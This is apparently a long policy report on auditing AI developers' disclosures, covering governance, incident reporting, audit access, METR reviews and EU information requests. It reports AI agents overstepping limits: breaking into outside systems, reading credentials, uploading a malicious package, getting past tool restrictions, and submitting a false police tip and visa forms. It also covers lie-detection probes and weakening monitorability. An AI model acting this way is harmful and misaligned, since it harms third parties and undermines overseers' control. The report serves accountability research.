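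A developer can disclose the level of security it intends for its model weights without revealing details that would help someone steal them. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, ties its safeguards to security levels from the research organisation RAND, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it credit for this.

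## Governance: records of oversight, incidents and effects on society

Governance includes who decides to release a model and what the developer records and reports once people are using it. A system card can show that a model did badly on a test without making clear who decided to release the model anyway. Governance is hard to audit from documents alone, but incidents offer a partial check. When a model does something harmful or embarrassing, outsiders can sometimes establish what happened and when, and compare this with what the developer disclosed.

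### Seven criteria

| Criterion | What the developer should disclose | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Who has it, and who can overrule them | A release that they delayed or cancelled |
| Oversight | Board committees or outside bodies, their members and powers | Their decisions |
| Whistleblowing | How staff and contractors can raise concerns, and what protects them | The number of reports and what came of them |
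| Usage rules | How the company finds violations and what it does about them | Counts of warnings, bans and appeals |
| Incidents | What it will report, to whom and how soon | The dates of real incidents and reports |
| Commitments to governments | The exact promise and its deadline | Whether the company kept it |
| Effects after release | Who uses the models, for what, and with what harm | Figures that readers can compare from year to year |

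The general index divides most of these subjects between its accountability indicators and several other groups.

OpenAI has published something on most of these subjects. A safety committee of its board can stop model releases, according to The Verge Today's September 2024 article *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee by then. The article compares the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on content and has no members from Meta's board of directors. A committee of directors is less independent than the Oversight Board, though it probably has better access to the company's staff and records.

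There is some evidence that OpenAI does stop work. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was still holding back a larger training run. The reason was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did things their developers hadn't intended. The interview is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a record of who made the decision and why.

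OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more formal. The company published it in May 2026 and presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU duties and OpenAI OpCo LLC for the Californian ones, which matters to anyone who wants to complain or sue. Automated monitoring, employees and users can trigger the company's incident response plan.

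Such documents can go out of date quickly. In May OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By mid-August it had dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This source is an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, so an auditor should treat it as a lead to check. Moving the work needn't weaken it, but a reader of the May document would need to know who does it now.

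Under OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can report AI safety concerns and retaliation, and are invited to report problems the policy doesn't list. Contractors have to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The document satisfies an indicator for whether a policy exists, but it can't show whether anyone has used the policy or how the company treated them afterwards.

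OpenAI's promises to governments are much harder to check than the promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and will support state legislation until Congress acts. There is no deadline or agreed measure for judging whether OpenAI has pushed for those requirements.

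### Four practices at thirteen organisations

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses on what happens after models are released. It covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The non-profit checked four practices based on its 2023 guidance and rated progress between 2025 and 2026 as limited, moderate or significant, with separate ratings for "practice leaders" and the rest of the field.

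| Practice | Practice leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two entries because the published report rates the rest of the field's progress on usage as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Under either rating, only the leaders made significant progress, and only on usage.

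Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies have warned about entry-level jobs and changing skill requirements, but haven't published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour. They report AI-generated or uploaded child sexual abuse material, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society, and they put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on wider safety concerns.

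Some of these gaps have practical causes. When a company gives away a model's weights, it can't see what people do with them on their own machines. It can study how people use a chatbot it runs itself, and Partnership on AI thinks it can do this without compromising privacy. In environmental reporting, the problem is that companies calculate the figures they publish in different ways.

The report also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which alone can't create the trust that public information does. The confidential incident reports in the California and New York laws are an example of private disclosure.

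Partnership on AI's members include AI companies. A company may be readier to adopt a practice that its peers helped to write, but this membership also gives the body a reason to be encouraging. The ratings cover groups of organisations, so a customer can't use them to choose between two developers. They also measure change. A company that published nothing in 2025 and one page in 2026 has made more progress than one that published detailed figures in both years, even though the second is much more transparent. A review of published documents can show that nobody reports a certain harm, but not how often the harm occurs.

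### Incidents as tests

An auditor using an incident to test disclosure needs to know what happened, when the developer found out, when it published and what it left out. There is plenty of material for this from the summer and autumn of 2026, mostly about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools and often web access.

| Incident | Who made it public first | Developer's own account |
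|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face | July |
| Claude models got into outside systems during three security tests | Anthropic | 30 July |
| A Claude model took forbidden actions in a UK government test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Assessment on 23 October |
| OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with posts | Outside researchers, 4 September | Confirmed on 5 September |
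| A Claude model got into another outside system in January | Anthropic | 9 September |
| Claude models submitted forms on government websites | Anthropic and Philadelphia police, 9 October | 9 October |

In three of the six cases, someone outside the company disclosed the incident before the company did. The first case in the series was the Hugging Face break-in. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to law enforcement. The group also reports that the agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. If that timeline is right, the delay was a failure of detection, and a promise to publish promptly would not have shortened it.

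OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says its review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic made it public on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

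Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Few companies have described a search in this much detail, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that its first one fell short. But Claude is Anthropic's own model, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the transcripts.

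All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. When judging the severity of the incidents, Anthropic emphasised that the models stuck to the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. But it also disclosed that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic released that transcript so others could check its analysis.

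Readers need the details of an incident as well as the developer's verdict on it. SecurityWeek reports that in the Mythos 5 case the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen third parties installed it, and the model used it to get into a real security company's systems. Anthropic's phrase "within a narrow scope" fairly describes what the model was trying to do, but it may not describe the effect on those fifteen third parties.

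In the UK test, by contrast, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Because an outside tester ran the exercise and published first, Anthropic had no say in whether the public found out.

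### Anthropic's October report and the false tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about less serious behaviour. The cases fall into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
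- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic said most of this was "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicides. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there.

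Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip and two days before the public report. The police then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They were still angry about the tip and about not hearing of it for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). They said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators trying to find answers.

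The two dates can't show how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow reporting. Anthropic may have found the tip in July and delayed reporting it, or missed it until 5 October because its monitoring was poor. An auditor should ask when the company discovered an event as well as when it happened, because slow detection and slow reporting have different remedies.

Anthropic chose not to name the affected organisations, saying it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and to respect their wishes. It acknowledged that this meant giving less detail about each case. The first reason is a good one for the server with the software flaw. Neither reason seems to fit the Philadelphia police, who run a tip form that anyone can use and announced the incident themselves.

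The State Department's case also became public through the agency. According to an official's account in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a Claude model submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, the day before the report came out and about five months after the first application. The police had also heard only two days before publication, so the timing of some notifications seems to have depended more on the approaching report than on when each case was discovered. Anthropic did notify every agency involved and brief the White House.

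The company's description of the effects as "minimal" matches the evidence from both agencies, though in Philadelphia the tip failed to reach an investigator because it was labeled as spam. Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The web restriction is more useful to an auditor than a promise to do better, because a later report can show whether the company kept it in place.

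### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident was worse, because the company knew about it and didn't disclose it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, and promised a reporting framework in the coming weeks.

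It delivered on 16 September, 11 days later. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. OpenAI published six reports with it, on behaviour observed over the previous six months. The company may therefore have taken up to six months to disclose the oldest cases, a delay comparable to the one over Anthropic's visa applications. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

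The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. The EU code's deadlines run from the moment a developer becomes aware of an incident. This is fair to a company that discovers an incident late, but the deadline never starts for one that doesn't look for incidents. Under a 15-day rule, for example, Anthropic could have been on time or more than two months late with the Philadelphia tip, depending on when someone at the company first noticed it. If developers published the dates of the event, its discovery and the report, readers could judge both their monitoring and their candour.

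OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the EU code, which does set reporting deadlines, but acknowledges that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US "wouldn't actually cover these events", and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The false tip probably falls outside those laws too, since it injured nobody and had no obvious connection to a catastrophic risk.

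Voluntary frameworks can fill this gap, and OpenAI's is better than having none. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides which behaviour qualifies. The wiki incident is a good test of the framework because it caused little measurable harm and OpenAI had already chosen once not to publish it. If outsiders find another such case before OpenAI reports it, that will be stronger evidence of how well the framework works than its wording is.

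### What a securities filing adds

A company that sells securities to the public can face lawsuits and regulatory action for omitting or misstating material facts in what it tells investors. Its filings therefore tend to contain numbers that its system cards don't.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 showed quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. In the 2025 general index, Anthropic had satisfied none of the nine indicators on computing power.

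These figures cover the whole company, not the training of one model, so they don't answer the index's questions, and nobody could work out a model's energy use from them. They matter for governance because the company has to pay for commitments on that scale mostly out of future sales, which raises the question of how easily it could delay a profitable release. The filing can't show that money has influenced any decision about safety. But an auditor can use it to judge how much pressure the people who can stop a release may be under, which would not normally be found in a safety framework.

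Filings need only cover what matters to investors, so a filing from a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue is unlikely to mention a false tip to a police force.

### What departing staff have said

Former employees can describe how a company applies its procedures, which readers can't learn from its published policies. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, disagrees with Coxon more about whether the company is handling the danger well than about the danger itself. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the current models to be low-risk.

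The other departure bears more directly on disclosure because David Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which graders and journalists rely on. He had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

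Robinson was in a position to know how the reports were put together, so the criticism deserves weight. But "broken" is a judgement and OpenAI's answer is just as general, so an auditor can't use either to change a score. A specific allegation, such as that managers removed a bad result from a named system card, would be more useful because a regulator or an outside reviewer with access could check it. People who leave aren't typical of the staff, and those who stay have jobs and often shares to protect. One resignation is a reason to look more closely at a company's reports, and several from the same team would be a stronger reason.

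### The developer that reports nothing

All this evidence makes companies that disclose less look better. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year, finds 8 of them and publishes all 8. Another has 40, finds 5 and publishes none. A comparison of published incidents would show 8 against 0, making the second developer look safer. The number published depends on how many incidents occur, how hard the developer looks for them and how much it is willing to publish, but a reader sees only the total.

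Anthropic appears in four of the six rows of the incident table above, partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. Meta's models have also got into another organisation's systems, according to Not For Private Gain. Companies that appear nowhere in the table may not have looked for incidents. Even the incidents that outsiders found are a skewed sample, because outsiders can find only misbehaviour that leaves traces outside the developer's own network, such as in a wiki's edit history.

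Disclosure can also hurt the company that discloses. The visa applications prompted the first "action" by the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The administration told AI companies that they must report incidents of this kind (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. A week later the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Publishing brought Anthropic bad headlines and a new obligation, though the obligation applies equally to competitors that had published nothing. If enforced, it reduces the advantage of silence. But if the reports go only to the government, readers will still see more bad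 news about the companies that also publish.

An auditor can reduce the bias by scoring how a developer reports incidents instead of how many it has. The auditor could give points to a developer that publishes its reporting rules, dates each event and its discovery, promptly notifies the people affected, and describes how it searched for incidents. A developer that reports no incidents would earn the last point only if it says how many runs it checked and how. Otherwise, the right entry is "not disclosed", which readers shouldn't take to mean a clean record.

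Incident counts are also more informative with a denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, although in this case the search had missed some runs. Even with a denominator, two years' counts aren't comparable if the developer's ability to see misbehaviour changes. Fortune reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. If OpenAI publishes fewer incident reports next year, its models may have behaved better, or its staff may have been less able to see misbehaviour.

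## Audits that see unpublished information

Someone who could read OpenAI's internal logs and question its staff would be more likely to find out which explanation was right. A practice audit gives an outsider this kind of access. For one claim a developer might make in each domain, the table compares what the public can check with what an auditor would need to see.

| Domain | Claim | What outsiders can check | What an auditor would need |
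|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | We left out sites that opted out | Whether the crawler visited their own site | The dataset, and records of what the filters removed |
| Personal information | We erase deleted chats within 30 days | Whether a chat disappears from their own account | Storage systems, backups and contractors' copies |
| Safety | Our system card reports every test we ran | Whether the card contradicts other documents | All the test runs, including abandoned ones |
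| Governance | Our safety committee approved the release | Whether the committee exists | Minutes, the papers members read, and interviews |

Auditors can't verify everything, even with access to unpublished information. Minutes can show that a committee met, but not whether its members felt free to object, which is one reason to interview them. Auditors also find it hard to prove that something never happened. With every log at a company, they could report that a thorough search found no more break-ins, but not that no more had occurred.

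### Records that have to exist first

Access is of little use if the developer didn't keep the records. An auditor who arrives a year after a release needs to know which version of the dataset went into the model, which filters ran on it, what each safety test produced, and who approved the release on what evidence. A team that overwrites its dataset every month can't answer the first question, even if it wants to. The records also need dates and some protection against later editing, or the auditor can't tell whether someone changed them before the audit.

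The records also have to be searchable. Anthropic missed its January incident in its first search and found it while preparing transcripts for METR. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would probably never have found the incident.

Keeping records can conflict with privacy. A developer that stores every chat for auditors can't also keep a promise to delete chats. It could delete the text and keep a log showing which chats it deleted and when, which might be enough for a privacy auditor. But someone investigating how people misuse the model would want the text.

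### Scope and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because a model can do harm even if the company uses it only internally.

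These categories fit safety and governance much better than data and privacy. They include theft of user data but don't clearly include copying books without permission or training on the chats of people who opted out. Authors and privacy regulators might still need a different kind of audit, even if every leading developer accepted this one.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, where auditors see more unpublished information, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the organisation.

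At AAL-3, auditors would assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so even a good audit today cannot rule out that the company has misled its auditors about something important.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect its secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to read. That seems riskier, since someone would have to check the summary against the documents, and the model might be the company's own.

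Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A change to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change. This would stop a company from citing a favorable audit of a model it has since replaced.

### How much access is enough

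Auditors usually ask for more access than companies want to give, and until recently little research measured how much the extra access helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor, and computing power, measured by the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At higher levels it received the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), starting with those nearest the output.

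The experiments covered three tasks. In one, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can range from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

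In another task, the probe had to catch a developer cheating. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's real answer to a different one, as if a bank answered a question about one loan applicant with its decision on another. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it ranked a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer, closest to the input, by 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.7. That average includes the weakest probes and the smallest numbers of queries.

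The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight LLMs with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, a probe with no access to an LLM's hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 after training on just 100 transcripts, and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor could make do with one layer for this task. Full access improved the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

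The lie detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which the model changes the answer it gives under neutral conditions, the detectors scored just below 0.5 on two of the models. More access sometimes made this worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should also report which kinds of lie it was trained to find.

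These results are a good reason not to set one access rule for every audit. A company that won't open its model to an auditor measuring bias could offer more queries instead, and the audit might lose little. But an auditor who receives only yes-or-no answers through the company's own interface can't tell whether the company is swapping them. The fairness and cheating tests used small artificial models with five input features, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. The study also didn't test access to documents, logs or staff, which an auditor would need to check most claims about governance and training data. Goyal and colleagues think their method could be extended to documents and logs.

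### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its risk reports, Anthropic estimates how much danger its models pose and explains its reasoning. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous content, had a gap related to chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months. An outsider reading the company's published safeguards would have had little chance of finding this gap.

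The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more likely. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and the limitations of that monitoring.

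Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change any of its conclusions.

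METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Limited capability will protect people less as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

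These judgements are consistent. A doctor can think a young patient is probably healthy and still consider the test results too poor to rule out a disease. But a reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss most of what METR thought of the evidence.

METR's finding about monitoring is the most relevant to disclosure audits. Anthropic's internal report contains examples that the public version omits, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Still, a disclosure auditor would probably have given the public report credit for its long appendix on monitoring, which included limitations, and could not have known that the missing examples were unfavourable.

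Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to the review, but an earlier METR review did lead to changes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered automated research (AI that does AI research) and found that the report didn't support its conclusion. METR published both that review and an updated one that anticipated revisions to the report, and explained how they differed, so readers could see the criticism as well as the corrected result.

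### More access and more redactions

On 15 October, five days before METR published the misalignment review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described a much closer arrangement. The company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of training. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It also said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

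Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish but can require redactions.

METR published two results of high-access work on 5 November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it had the private report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, this time for models as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

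The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

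In October, METR saw one document and published its review in full. In November it saw far more and its conclusions were better supported, but readers saw a smaller share of the evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and the public cannot check METR's interpretation.

These terms are still better than those for the outside investigation at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Investigators need to be able to add questions when they find something unexpected.

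Some outside audits have covered several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside developers. METR stated that, apart from cases it noted explicitly, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this is short and discloses no secrets, so there is little excuse for omitting it from an audit.

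### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose several protections:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, wait for a set period first.
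- Researchers urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The proposal also includes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors have an interest in the proposal, because more auditing could mean more work for their employers. Three work for METR, and others work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures. However, the proposed rules on independence would also restrict those employers.

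Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

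The point about authority is the strongest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The point about social ties is a good reason for METR to keep conflicted staff off the relevant reviews, though its published conclusions don't look lenient. METR called one report inadequate and suggested that models might have crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds. Readers still can't know whether an auditor with fewer such ties would have been harsher.

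Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The same questions about independence apply to both, including who pays for their work and what other business they do with Anthropic.

### The AI Office's requests

The EU's AI Office can request information from developers without being invited to audit them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one before it risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or ask for specific changes.

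The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the EU, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

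Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name the recipients. She told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, the Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. It wrote to developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions on copyright.

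The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside recommendations. The last two topics show that the regulator is checking on private audits as well as on the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The publicly known questions about data deal with copyright, not personal information.

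On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents attacked outside systems. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Public reports don't make clear whether it sent those requests in the August round or later.

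The documents aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were evasive or the office wanted something unusual. But if the report is right, two developers that publish hundreds of pages on safety didn't volunteer enough for a regulator investigating specific incidents.

The AI Act also may not cover these incidents. It has an exemption for research, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The agents escaped during tests, before anyone had sold those models to a customer for that purpose. If the lawyers are right, the office could have few powers over the tests in which a model first misbehaved, despite having full powers over the model once it is released.

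*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that by 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies and could open formal probes as early as that month. Nothing public suggests that it has fined anyone or found a breach.

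A request for information is also weaker than an audit in one respect, because the company writes the answers. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The AI Office already has the power to evaluate models, and doing so would give it evidence that didn't come from the company.

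### What a reader can do with a confidential finding

METR depends on Anthropic for access but publishes its conclusions. The AI Office doesn't need Anthropic's permission, but it has published neither its questions nor the answers. The public would learn more from an auditor with a legal right to see unpublished information and a duty to publish its findings. Companies would reasonably fear leaks, though, and any breach at the auditor would expose several competitors' secrets at once.

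Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. This helps only if someone who receives the full version has the power and motive to act on it. If the report reveals a problem, the board can fix it quietly, which protects users, or ignore it, and outsiders can't tell which. A regulator with the same report is harder for the company to ignore.

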